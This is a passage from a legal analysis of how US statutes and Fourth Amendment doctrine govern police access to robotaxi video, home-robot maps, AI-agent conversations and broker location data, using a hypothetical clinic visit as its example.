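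The law may treat the video differently if the robotaxi company stores it with a separate cloud provider. The robotaxi company is then the cloud provider's customer, and Pell and Salgado count data that a business uploads to run its operations as content. Under that reading, police would need a warrant to get the clip from the cloud provider but not from the robotaxi company. The warrant requirement protects the company from having its files taken without its knowledge more than it protects the woman in the video. The Justice Department's policy is to ask the business first, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026).

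### Home robots

A home robot's maker has a stronger case for being covered than a robotaxi company does, because it receives data from the owner's machine and processes that data for the owner. Turning the data into a map for the owner seems to be remote computing. Storing video for the owner to watch in the app is an even clearer example. If the robot carries video calls, its maker probably counts as a communication service for those calls.

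The government could answer that the company mainly sells vacuum cleaners and that the map is incidental. It could also argue that a map is not a communication, although the 1986 Act defines an electronic communication to include a transfer of data "of any nature". Finally, it could argue that the definition excludes signals from a tracking device, which another federal statute defines as a device that permits the tracking of the movement of a person or object. That exclusion might cover a log of the robot's position, but it does not fit a floor plan or a video of the kitchen well.

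Data from home robots may also fail the Act's condition that a company store it "solely" for the customer. iRobot and 1X have both used customers' data to improve their products. A court that followed the California Court of Appeal could find that this use alone removes the Act's protection, even for video from a bedroom.

### Watching or listening live

The SCA covers stored data. To intercept the contents of a conversation as it happens, police generally need an order under the Wiretap Act. Lawyers sometimes call this a "superwarrant" because it requires more than probable cause. Police must also show that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. They must avoid recording irrelevant conversations as far as possible. An order lasts at most 30 days, after which they have to apply again.

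Police would need a wiretap order under the federal Wiretap Act to have a robotaxi company secretly switch on its cabin microphones, provided the passengers reasonably believed that nobody was listening. The same applies to a home robot's microphone. The Ninth Circuit interpreted the Act in a 2003 case about FBI eavesdropping through a car's emergency system. It accepted that a court can order the company operating such a system to help, but the help must cause a minimum of interference with the customer's service.

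The Wiretap Act does not cover video without sound. In *United States v. Torres* (1984), FBI agents hid cameras in suspected bomb-makers' safe houses. The Seventh Circuit held that the Act did not apply to the silent video, but it used several of the Act's conditions to decide what the Fourth Amendment required. A judge asked to approve a live feed from a robot in someone's bedroom would probably apply similar conditions. Those conditions would be much harder to argue for with a robotaxi's video of the street.

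Copying the patient's prompts as they reach the AI company is also an interception. But police do not need a wiretap order if one party to the communication consented to the interception in advance. If the AI company counts as a party, the government could argue that the company's consent is enough. The argument for keeping AI companies outside the SCA could therefore weaken the Wiretap Act's protection as well.

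Police can use a pen register order to collect non-content data in real time. The pen register statute, also part of the 1986 Act, covers a communication's addressing and routing information but not its content. If a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation, the judge must issue the order. According to Lawfare, this standard is lower than the one section 2703(d) sets for comparable stored data, so police may find it easier to collect data about future connections than past ones.

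What police can learn about an agent from the order depends on where they use it. If the agent works in a browser on the AI company's computers, a pen register on the patient's home connection would show contact with that company but not with the clinic. A pen register at the AI company could show the agent connecting to the clinic's website, if the company can tell which traffic belongs to the patient.

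It should not show what the agent typed into the booking form, since that is content. Full web addresses are harder to classify. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that addresses showing which Facebook page a person had been viewing were not content, but said that an address containing someone's search terms could be. An agent's web traffic may include both kinds of address.

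### Vehicle data

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 offers people in robotaxis little protection because it covers only event data recorders, which store technical data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. The federal definition excludes video and sound. The data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others generally need the owner's or lessee's consent, or authorisation from a court or administrative authority, to access the data, with exceptions for official safety investigations, emergency medical help and research.

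The owner of a robotaxi is normally its operator or another company, so the Act gives the passenger no control over the data. For someone who owned their self-driving car, the Act would cover only a few seconds of crash data, not a month of routes. It also does not require a court to find probable cause before authorising access.

State law adds little. California requires autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Texas requires autonomous vehicles to have a recording device. These rules help establish who caused a crash, but they also ensure that there is data for police to request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2022 that few states had specific laws on police access to autonomous vehicles' data, according to Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are the Newest Mass Surveillance Tool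 of Law Enforcement*.

### California's warrant law

California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), which took effect in 2016, is considerably stronger than the SCA. In a criminal investigation, state and local police generally need a warrant to compel a service provider to produce information about electronic communications, including non-content data but not basic subscriber information. Police also need a warrant to compel anyone other than a device's "authorized possessor" to produce information the device has stored or generated, including its past locations.

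Under this second rule, police need a warrant to get the home robot's map from its manufacturer because the patient owns the robot. This applies whether or not the manufacturer is a communications company. The rule also covers the phone location data that the robotaxi company holds about the patient.

It is much less useful for the robotaxi's own recordings. The operator owns the car and is therefore its authorised possessor, so the device rule does not stop police from subpoenaing the operator for cabin or street video. The patient could argue that a passenger possesses the car during the ride, but the operator still controls it and has it back by the time police ask. The trip log is a less clear case, because the patient created part of it by using the app on a phone.

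Unlike the SCA, CalECPA lets a defendant ask a court to exclude evidence obtained in violation of it. Police who obtain data in an emergency must apply to a court for approval within three court days. But the law does not bind federal agents, and it is hard to enforce outside a criminal case. Justin Sanchez, the scooter rider who sued Los Angeles, also relied on CalECPA, but the Ninth Circuit held that it did not authorise a lawsuit like his. The ACLU of Northern California (2025) told the California Supreme Court that CalECPA would not adequately protect Californians if the court narrowed the SCA.

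Another California law, from 2022, bars communications companies based in the state from complying with another state's warrant or subpoena if they know, or should know, that it concerns an abortion that is legal in California. If the clinic provides abortions, this law could protect the patient's conversation with an agent. Whether it protects the robotaxi's trip log again depends on whether a court considers the operator a communications company.

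### Other recent state laws

Since 2019, Utah has required police to get a warrant, with some exceptions, for data that people send to remote computing services. In 2025, Montana restricted its government's ability to buy or demand sensitive personal data.

A California law passed in 2025, AB 45, allows companies to collect or use data about people at family planning centres only as far as needed to provide what the person requested. A robotaxi company can evidently record the drop-off point, since the passenger asked to go there. Keeping identifiable video of a woman at the door would be harder to justify because she requested nothing, although the company could argue that the car needs its cameras to drive safely.

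Virginia's 2025 law on licence-plate readers limits the purposes for which police may use them and generally requires police to delete the data after 21 days. It regulates police systems, so it would not ordinarily limit how long a robotaxi company may keep street video. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it does not determine when police may read a conversation.

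### What the statutes add for the clinic visit

The table lists the minimum police would probably need under these statutes in an ordinary criminal investigation. The Constitution may require more. Under *Chatrie*, for example, obtaining the phone's position is a search even where no statute covers it.

| Record | Statute | Minimum process | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the agent | SCA, if the operator is covered; CalECPA | Warrant in practice | Coverage is unsettled, and the operator may disclose in an emergency |
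| Email and calendar at their provider | SCA; CalECPA | Warrant in practice | The agent's operator may have another copy |
| Agent account details and session times | SCA | Subpoena | They show when the patient used the agent and how the patient paid |
| Agent's action log | SCA, if the operator is covered; CalECPA | Section 2703(d) order for non-content data; warrant for content or in California | Web addresses can be hard to classify |
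| Appointment at the clinic | Federal health privacy rules | Grand jury subpoena | No probable cause needed |
| Phone position held by the robotaxi company | CalECPA | Warrant in California; elsewhere often no statutory rule | The SCA probably does not apply |
| Trip log | Possibly CalECPA | Subpoena, unless CalECPA applies | The operator may be free to volunteer it |
| Stored cabin video | Usually none | Subpoena | The Wiretap Act covers live sound, not silent video |
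| Street video | Usually none | Subpoena | Bystanders have no account and get no notice |
| Home robot's map or video | Possibly SCA; CalECPA | Warrant in California; elsewhere a warrant if the SCA covers it | The maker's own use of the data may defeat SCA coverage |
| Card payment | Right to Financial Privacy Act | Subpoena, usually with notice if a federal agency asks | Grand juries and state police are exempt |

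## Whether the warrant is valid and who can challenge it

Even where police need a warrant, they can get one that is too broad. The magistrate who decides usually hears only from the police, so most challenges to a warrant come later, when a defendant asks a court to exclude the evidence. The robbery in *Chatrie* took place in 2019, and the courts still haven't settled whether the warrant was valid.

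### Who decided what in *Chatrie*

Twenty-five days after the robbery, police asked a Virginia magistrate to approve a three-step process that Google had worked out with law enforcement officials. The police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union, covering about seven hectares. The magistrate signed the warrant, and Google produced the following data, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

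| Step | What Google produced | Users | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle from 4.20 to 5.20 p.m., without names | 19 | The magistrate, by approving the circle and the hour |
| 2 | Positions anywhere from 3.50 to 5.50 p.m., without names | 9 | Police, after Google objected to a longer list |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 | Police |

For the second and third steps, the warrant said that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew about the crime. It did not require them to succeed. The second step also removed the geographic boundary, which mattered more than the extra hour. Three of the nine users had travelled to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

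The majority left the warrant's validity to the lower court. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional because they let officers obtain more sensitive data without persuading a magistrate that it would reveal evidence of the crime. The officers first asked for the unbounded data and account details of all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted, so a company was doing the job that the Fourth Amendment gives to a magistrate.

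The government defended every step, arguing that police had probable cause to believe Google held information that would help solve the robbery and that the officers' discretion was reasonable. Jackson has the better argument. Courts normally let officers decide how to carry out a warrant, but choosing whose movements to follow across a city is a decision about what to search. The problem is also easy to fix. In 2021, a federal magistrate judge in Washington approved a geofence warrant that required investigators to come back to him before Google identified anyone.

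Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government but also had doubts about the second step. He thought the first step was narrow enough because a robber and any accomplices would have arrived, waited and left within roughly that area and time. He was unsure whether police could then follow the phones everywhere, or whether the Fourth Amendment allows multi-stage warrants at all, since judges are not supposed to manage a search as it happens. He would prefer a single stage, in which police get all the data inside the circle at once and courts restrict what they may do with innocent people's information.

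That might have worked well at the credit union, because nobody would have followed the other users home. It would work less well at a clinic, where being on the list is itself sensitive. A later restriction on use would not stop a detective from learning that a patient had been there.

The case is now back in the Fourth Circuit, which had upheld Chatrie's conviction in a one-sentence ruling with many separate opinions (*United States v. Chatrie*, 2025). A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. By 20 October, the court had scheduled argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). It does not appear to have ruled yet.

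### Whether any geofence warrant can be valid

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that all geofence warrants are unconstitutional, so under that ruling better drafting would not make one valid. Investigators had used a geofence warrant to identify the robbers who attacked a postal driver in Mississippi, and Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer it. The court held that such warrants are general warrants because they "never include a specific user to be identified". The ruling binds federal judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

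Kerr argues that the size of the database should not matter. A computer that checks an account and finds no match reveals only that the phone was somewhere else, much as a drug dog that does not alert reveals nothing about what else is in a suitcase. Google could have organised its files differently without changing what police learned.

He also relies on *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). After demonstrators injured police officers at Stanford University's hospital, police got a warrant to search the student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify the attackers. The Supreme Court allowed the search because police had reason to believe the evidence was there, even though they had no named suspect and nobody at the newspaper had done anything wrong.

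*Zurcher* is a good answer to the Fifth Circuit's objection about the missing name, but it does not fully answer the objection about scale. The newspaper had some photographs of one demonstration, while Google had years of travel records from people all over the world. Chatrie's lawyers relied instead on *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), where the Supreme Court held that police with a warrant to search a bar needed probable cause for each customer they searched. Kerr replies that a geofence is like seeing who is in the bar without searching them. That fairly describes the first step in *Chatrie*, but at the second step police also obtained records of some people's movements outside the geofence.

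The Supreme Court's opinion partly supports each side. Justice Kagan pointed to police access to an "all-encompassing database" as an added reason why obtaining even two hours of data was a search, which fits the Fifth Circuit's concern. But she also wrote that particularity usually depends on how much area and time a search covers, and she cited the pages of Kerr's brief arguing that courts can always find a way to draft a warrant for new technology. Those pages discuss *Karo*, where the government had argued that no warrant could describe the place to be searched because agents were using the beeper to find it. The Court answered that a warrant could describe the object, the reasons for tracking it and the length of the surveillance.

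I think that citation makes a complete ban less likely, though it decides nothing.

Judges and advocates disagree about geofence warrants. According to the Supreme Court, most of the seven Fourth Circuit judges who held in 2025 that a search had occurred also considered the warrant defective. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that Judge Wilkinson, who found that no search had occurred, warned against "emergent judicial hostility toward this new investigative tool". The ACLU's *Rights Groups to Supreme Court* argues that courts should reject geofence warrants in every case. CDT (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the three steps did not cure this warrant's faults. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Chatrie v. United States* (2026) urged the justices to avoid an all-or-nothing ruling and called for legislation.

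### Video from every car near a crime

A request for all robotaxi video near a crime is also a reverse warrant, since it starts from a place and time. *Zurcher* supports such a request more strongly than it supports a geofence warrant, because the operator, like the newspaper, has pictures of events in public. But police still need reason to believe the pictures exist. On the earlier estimates, the chance that at least one car from a fleet of 1,000 passed a given spot within ten minutes ranged from 19% to 88%, depending on traffic and how many cars were working. At the low end, a magistrate could reasonably want more evidence, such as a witness who saw a robotaxi go by.

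Suppose someone assaults a man outside the clinic at 9.10 and a witness does remember a robotaxi. Police could draft their request in either of these ways.

| | Narrow request | Overbroad request |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | The assault at 9.10 | "Criminal activity" in the area |
| Place | The street for 100 metres either side of the clinic door | The surrounding square mile |
| Time | 9.05 to 9.15 | The whole day |
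| Recordings | Outward-facing video | All data, including cabin video and trip logs |
| People | Those who took part in the assault or saw it; other faces stay blurred | Anyone police choose to identify |
| More data | Police return to the magistrate | The operator supplies it on request |
| Afterwards | Police seal or delete unrelated video | Police keep everything |

If the 1,000 cars are spread evenly over a city of 47 square miles, about the size of San Francisco, the narrow request would produce roughly one minute of driving on average, and the overbroad one would produce about 510 hours. The overbroad request would also show who visited the clinic throughout the day and who rode there, although police have no reason to connect most of those people with the assault.

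The square mile is plausible, since the 2019 warrant for Waymo video in Chandler covered about that much, though for only half an hour. A square mile is more than 36 times the area of the circle in *Chatrie*.

The Constitution does not clearly require every term in the narrow request. Kerr thinks the Constitution restricts the use of unrelated data, but other lawyers may see blurring and deletion as merely good practice. Police might also avoid the issue by using a subpoena, if obtaining a short street clip is not a search of anyone in it.

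### Finding a user from a prompt

In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case used a warrant to find a ChatGPT user from his prompts. They knew the suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover investigator about two prompts unrelated to the crime and shared ChatGPT's responses. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified him by that prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025 and the response. It ordered OpenAI to disclose his name, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for that month.

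This request was much narrower than one for everyone who typed a common phrase. Investigators already had reason to suspect the person who wrote the prompt, and its exact words, date and response would probably match only one account. The demand for a month of session histories is harder to justify, because a name and a few internet addresses might have been enough to identify him.

Suppose police investigating the assault ask an AI company for every user who mentioned the clinic that week. If the company has 500 million users and one in 100,000 mentioned it, 5,000 people would match. Even if the attacker were among them, each match would have only a one-in-5,000 chance of being the right person. Police would also have a list of people interested in the clinic.

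A rarer search phrase reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), police investigating a fatal house fire in Denver asked Google who had searched for the address in the previous 15 days. Google found only eight accounts. Colorado's supreme court considered the warrant specific enough, but assumed without deciding that it was defective because police lacked probable cause specific to each user.

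Kerr himself distinguishes location data from the contents of unknown people's accounts, which he says raise "very different constitutional concerns". His defence of database searches also depends on the filter being "dumb", meaning that it only checks for a match. A search for an exact sentence about Sherlock Holmes fits that description, but a request for an AI system to find every user who seemed to be planning an assault does not, because the system would have to interpret everyone's conversations.

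### Good faith and emergencies

Evidence obtained under an invalid warrant is still admissible if police reasonably relied on the warrant. The Supreme Court created this good-faith exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984). It reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that when an officer relies on a magistrate's decision, there is usually no misconduct to deter. The exception does not apply if the officer misled the magistrate, if the magistrate abandoned their neutral role, or if the warrant was so plainly deficient that no reasonable officer would have trusted it.

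The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. The defendants in *Smith* and *Seymour* lost for the same reason. The U.S. Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit free to reconsider good faith, but according to NC Criminal Law, the exception will almost certainly apply. Justice Alito complained that the ruling would therefore change nothing for Chatrie. Justice Kagan replied that *Leon*, the case that created the exception, lets courts decide the constitutional question first to guide police and magistrates in future.

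That guidance can matter a good deal to later defendants. An officer in Texas who sought a geofence warrant today would find it hard to claim ignorance of *Smith*. But courts have ruled so rarely on fleet video and prompts that they may well admit evidence from the first broad warrants for such data.

In an emergency, police may not need a warrant, and *Chatrie* left that exception in place. If someone forced a child into a car outside the clinic, police could immediately ask a robotaxi company for video of the street. The police in *Chatrie* could not have used this exception because they waited 25 days to apply for the warrant.

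### Who can object

People can assert only their own Fourth Amendment rights, even when police deliberately break the law. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working for the US tax authorities had a Bahamian banker's briefcase taken while the banker was at dinner, so that agents could photograph its contents. The papers led to evidence against Jack Payner, a customer of the bank. The Supreme Court held that Payner could not have the evidence excluded, because the briefcase was not his.

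If video of the assault also shows the woman walking into the clinic, the attacker cannot rely on her privacy to have the video excluded. Chatrie could challenge the warrant because police had obtained his own data, but the people whose trips to homes and a hospital troubled Jackson were not parties to the case.

The operator may be the only one able to object before police get the data. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that Google told the Supreme Court it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds. But Google received more than 11,000 such warrants in 2020 alone. A smaller company may not have the lawyers or the inclination to object.

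An operator can also object that a demand is vague or too burdensome for its own business, but courts have been reluctant to let companies assert their customers' rights. Prosecutors in Manhattan served 381 warrants on Facebook for users' accounts in a disability fraud investigation, and eventually charged 62 of those users. In 2017, New York's highest court held that Facebook could not appeal a judge's refusal to cancel the warrants.

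Customers can object early only if they know about the demand. Richard Kim knew about the warrant for his ChatGPT records, and his lawyers challenged it. Under the SCA, a judge can order a provider to keep a demand secret if telling the customer might lead to violence, flight, destroyed evidence or similar harm. Microsoft sued over these gag orders in 2016, saying it had received nearly 2,600 in 18 months and more than two-thirds had no end date. A federal judge let Microsoft argue that the orders violated its own freedom of speech, but not that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. Microsoft dropped the case after the Justice Department agreed to limit most orders to a year.

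The woman at the clinic door is worse off than Microsoft's customers because she would remain uninformed even without a gag order. The operator does not know her name and has no account through which to reach her. Officers who take the video under a warrant give a copy of the warrant to the company. If prosecutors never charge her, she will have no trial at which to challenge the evidence, and she cannot realistically sue over a search she does not know about. Even if she found out, she would first have to persuade a court that obtaining the clip was a search of her.

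## Data that companies volunteer, report or sell

A warrant requirement restrains police only when a company wouldn't otherwise share the record. If someone at the robotaxi company sees what looks like a crime in the patient's cabin video, the company can report it to the police without a judge first deciding whether there is probable cause. The AI agent's operator can similarly report a conversation that alarms its staff. Either company's data may also reach a broker that sells to government agencies.

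These disclosures can far outnumber formal demands. Governments sent OpenAI 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual abuse material.

### What police may see after a private search

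In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors keep papers stolen from J. C. McDowell because no official had taken part in the theft. A gas company had dismissed McDowell for alleged fraud and taken over his Pittsburgh office, where its representatives forced open his safes and desk. Some of his papers ended up with the Justice Department. McDowell could sue the people who took them, but he could not stop a grand jury from seeing the papers.

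*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) set out how far police may go without a warrant after a private search. Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Court held that he did not need a warrant, because his inspection revealed only what the employees could already have told him and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

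Police may be conducting their own search if they look further than the private party did. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered boxes of film to the wrong company. Employees there opened the packages and saw from the labels that the films were obscene, but did not watch them. FBI agents then watched the films without a warrant. The Court held that this was an unlawful search, though no opinion had a majority.

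*Walter* is a useful precedent for robotaxi video. If an employee watches two minutes of the patient's ride and gives police the whole recording, officers can watch those two minutes without a warrant. The rest resembles the unwatched films in *Walter*, if a court accepts that a passenger can expect privacy in cabin video.

### When software does the looking

Email and cloud companies find most known abuse images by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and identical files produce the same hash. After an employee has looked at an image and labeled it, the software can spot copies without anyone opening them.

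In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had flagged one of four images attached to an email as child pornography. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote that NCMEC was part of the government or at least its agent, and that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search. The court did not decide how the case would have come out if the analyst had opened only the flagged image.

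Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has opened. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), unrelated to the bank case of the same name, the Sixth Circuit let a detective open two files without a warrant because Google had matched them to known images, which made it virtually certain what he would see. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) required a warrant because nobody at Google had opened the defendants' files, so officers who opened them learned more than Google knew. Maher still lost his appeal because the good-faith exception applied.

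*Wilson* and *Maher* are in some tension with *Smith*, where the Supreme Court treated automatic telephone equipment like a human operator. In both situations, the government would like software to count as a person and a defendant would not. The reasoning in *Wilson* and *Maher* is stronger, because a detective opens a file to learn what is in it, and a matching hash does not tell him everything.

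Even *Miller* should help the government very little with conversations with an AI agent. OpenAI uses hash matching too, but its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists classifiers and reasoning models, which flag new text that seems to suggest violence. Those flags can be wrong, while a hash match hardly ever is. If software alone flagged the patient's chat, an officer who opened it would be reading something no one at OpenAI had read. But trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged conversations, and under *Jacobsen* police can then read whatever those staff have read.

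### When a company works for the government

All of this assumes that the company acted for itself. The leading case on when a company acts for the government instead is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal safety rules allowed, but did not require, railways to test some workers' breath and urine for alcohol and drugs. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that this made testing a private choice, because the rules overrode conflicting state laws and union agreements, forbade railways to bargain the power away and gave the government a right to some of the results. It found clear signs of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation". The unions still lost because the Court held that the tests were reasonable without a warrant.

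Lower courts usually ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help police or had its own reasons for searching. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), the Ninth Circuit treated an airline employee as a government agent. He had opened a traveller's case hoping for a reward from drug agents, who had paid him for earlier tips. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the same court held that Yahoo and Facebook had acted privately. Yahoo had told the FBI what its investigation was finding, but it had good business reasons to keep child abusers off its service.

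An incident in San Mateo, California, shows how quickly a company can move from one role towards the other. On 6 July 2026, a Waymo representative told police that two passengers looked drunk on the internal camera and were firing what appeared to be a gun out of the window, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). Police said that Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour first. Waymo's operator told the passengers that the car was having problems, and it stopped in a shopping centre car park, where about half a dozen officers ordered them out. The passengers were 15, and the gun was a toy. Police released them to their parents without arresting them, but a spokesperson told Neuman that charges might follow, depending on what the car's interior video showed.

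Up to the phone call, Waymo's role looks like that of the Federal Express employees. Bruce Schneier, a security expert interviewed by Neuman, compared the camera to a taxi driver's mirror and thought it fair for a company to want to know who had slashed its cushions. A company could also want to stop people from shooting from its cars. Waymo's actions after the call are less clearly private. Stumpf reports in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* that police worked with Waymo's operations team to trick the teenagers into staying in the car. If officers asked for that, Waymo was helping them detain the teenagers, and a court could treat the stop as government action.

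The police would still have a strong defence. The spokesperson said the passengers had "every right" to get out before officers arrived, and a report of gunfire from a moving car is a good reason to stop it. Officers could watch the part of the video that the Waymo representative had seen, but going back to the start of the ride to find out who had brought the drink would be harder to defend under *Walter*.

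### When AI companies call the police

In 2025, after a murder-suicide in Connecticut that reports had linked to ChatGPT, OpenAI said that people reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others and could go to the police if they saw an imminent threat, Gizmodo reported. Earlier, in June 2025, the company's software had flagged the account of the person who would later attack the school in Tumbler Ridge, and about a dozen employees had looked at it, according to Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. They banned the user but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the former user killed eight people, six of them at the school.

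O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision not to report the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be dangerous without ever telling a chatbot the target, means and date. It would have reported the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released the attacker's name.

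The policy OpenAI published in April 2026 keeps the phrase "imminent and credible risk" but again says that users need not have stated a plan. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent another Tumbler Ridge, but it will also send more innocent people's conversations to the police. Suppose the patient, furious about a missed diagnosis, tells the agent that they could kill the doctor. Most people who write that are only venting anger. A reviewer who thought the patient meant it could lawfully give police the conversation under the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, and the officers would learn why the patient was going to the clinic.

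Officials in two countries have pushed OpenAI to report more to police. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation if AI companies did not meet the government's expectations, according to The Logic, and OpenAI agreed to ministers' request to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. In Florida, prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it took to get media attention. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, said those questions should have triggered an alert to police, News From The States reported. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and sued it in June, and Uthmeier has since proposed making chatbot companies liable when their systems are involved in crimes, according to State AG Report.

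The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require companies to describe any procedures they have for alerting police to a risk of death or serious injury and to say how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. It would not require companies to have such procedures. A critical opinion piece, the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, accepts that the section seems reasonable on the surface but raises the concern that it could expose conversations to police review. The bill was before a Commons committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). It is uncertain whether existing Canadian law already obliged OpenAI to report the attacker, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

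### How much pressure makes a company a state agent

American courts have generally distinguished a duty to report from a duty to search. Federal law requires online providers to report child abuse material they know about but expressly does not require them to search for it, and this was an important reason why courts treated Google and Yahoo as private parties. If a statute ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for threats, the scanning would be much harder to defend as private, since the statute would go further than the rules in *Skinner*, which only permitted the tests.

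A law can also push companies to scan messages without explicitly requiring it. Park (2025), in *Digital Dog Sniffers*, examines the Cooper Davis Act, a proposal to make online companies report drug offences directly to the government. The Act would forbid companies from deliberately avoiding knowledge of violations. A known abuse image is illegal wherever it appears, but whether a message about pills is a drug deal depends on context, so companies would have an incentive to scan enormous numbers of innocent messages. Threats of violence are difficult to identify for the same reason, since "I could kill him" means very little by itself.

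Threats from politicians are harder to classify. A defendant in Florida could argue that OpenAI scanned his chats because the state was suing and investigating it. OpenAI would answer that it was already scanning in June 2025, long before Florida opened its investigation, and that no company wants its product to help a murderer. That answer would probably succeed, but it would be less convincing if officials had written the criteria or received the reports through a channel built to their specifications. Pressure from Canadian ministers helps an American defendant even less, because the Fourth Amendment does not ordinarily restrain foreign governments.

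In *Is Google a State Agent?* (2024), David Gray, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues that courts have drawn the line in the wrong place and that many large technology companies are already state agents under established doctrine. His reasons are that they routinely share the data they collect with the government, which has come to expect it, and that some now perform roles that once belonged only to governments. Because most corporate surveillance has purposes other than prosecuting people, he wants courts to require safeguards suited to each technology, balancing privacy against business interests and public safety, rather than make Google get a warrant to log a phone's position.

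Police do benefit enormously from data they did not have to collect, as Gray says, but expecting to benefit from data is different from asking for it. In *Skinner*, the government went further than expecting to benefit, because it had changed the law to make the tests possible. Gray's theory would also raise a constitutional question about nearly every large company's record-keeping. A year earlier, in *End-Running Warrants*, Sobel considered and rejected similar ways of widening the doctrine. He thought that treating more companies as performing a public function would have "monumental" side effects, and that a broader idea of government inducement would still leave too much uncovered. He wanted Congress to act instead.

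### Buying location data

Sobel was writing about agencies that pay for data. Phone apps, including ride-hailing apps, pass their users' locations to brokers, who combine and resell them. The Department of Homeland Security had spent millions of dollars with two brokers since 2017. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration had bought from one of them, Venntel, whose parent company claimed to have data on more than 150 million devices. Another broker, SafeGraph, sold week-long sets of data on visits to Planned Parenthood's 600 locations, showing where visitors came from and where they went next. It stopped in May 2022, but 32 other brokers were still selling similar data that August.

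The Stored Communications Act lets a phone company give non-content records to a private firm and doesn't cover brokers, so it does not stop the government from buying those records from a broker. The House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban such purchases, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026). The bill has not become law.

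The government argues that buying something is not a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought two magazines from an adult bookshop had neither searched nor seized anything by doing what any customer could do. The Defense Intelligence Agency has taken the same view of location data and does not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy it. Sobel reluctantly agrees with the result. He argues that phone users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data even though it is for sale, but that this is not enough, because an open-market purchase is not a search and does not turn the seller into a state agent.

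The best argument against treating a broker's sale like the one in *Macon* is that the bookseller there sold his own magazines, while a broker sells a record of where someone else has been. In *Stoner*, a hotel clerk could not give police permission to search a guest's room, and charging them for the key presumably would not have given him that power. *Chatrie*, decided three years after Sobel wrote, strengthens this argument. Justice Kagan treated Location History as belonging in an important sense to the user, and she worried about what a database lets police do, which is the same when they buy the database.

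*Jacobsen* remains an obstacle to this argument because private parties can ordinarily tell the government what they know. But the agent in that case looked only at what the employees had already found. A broker may never have looked up the patient, so an officer who types in the clinic's address may be the first to look. On that view, the query could be a search even if the payment was lawful. No appellate court had accepted or rejected the argument when Sobel wrote, and agencies have little reason to invite a test case.

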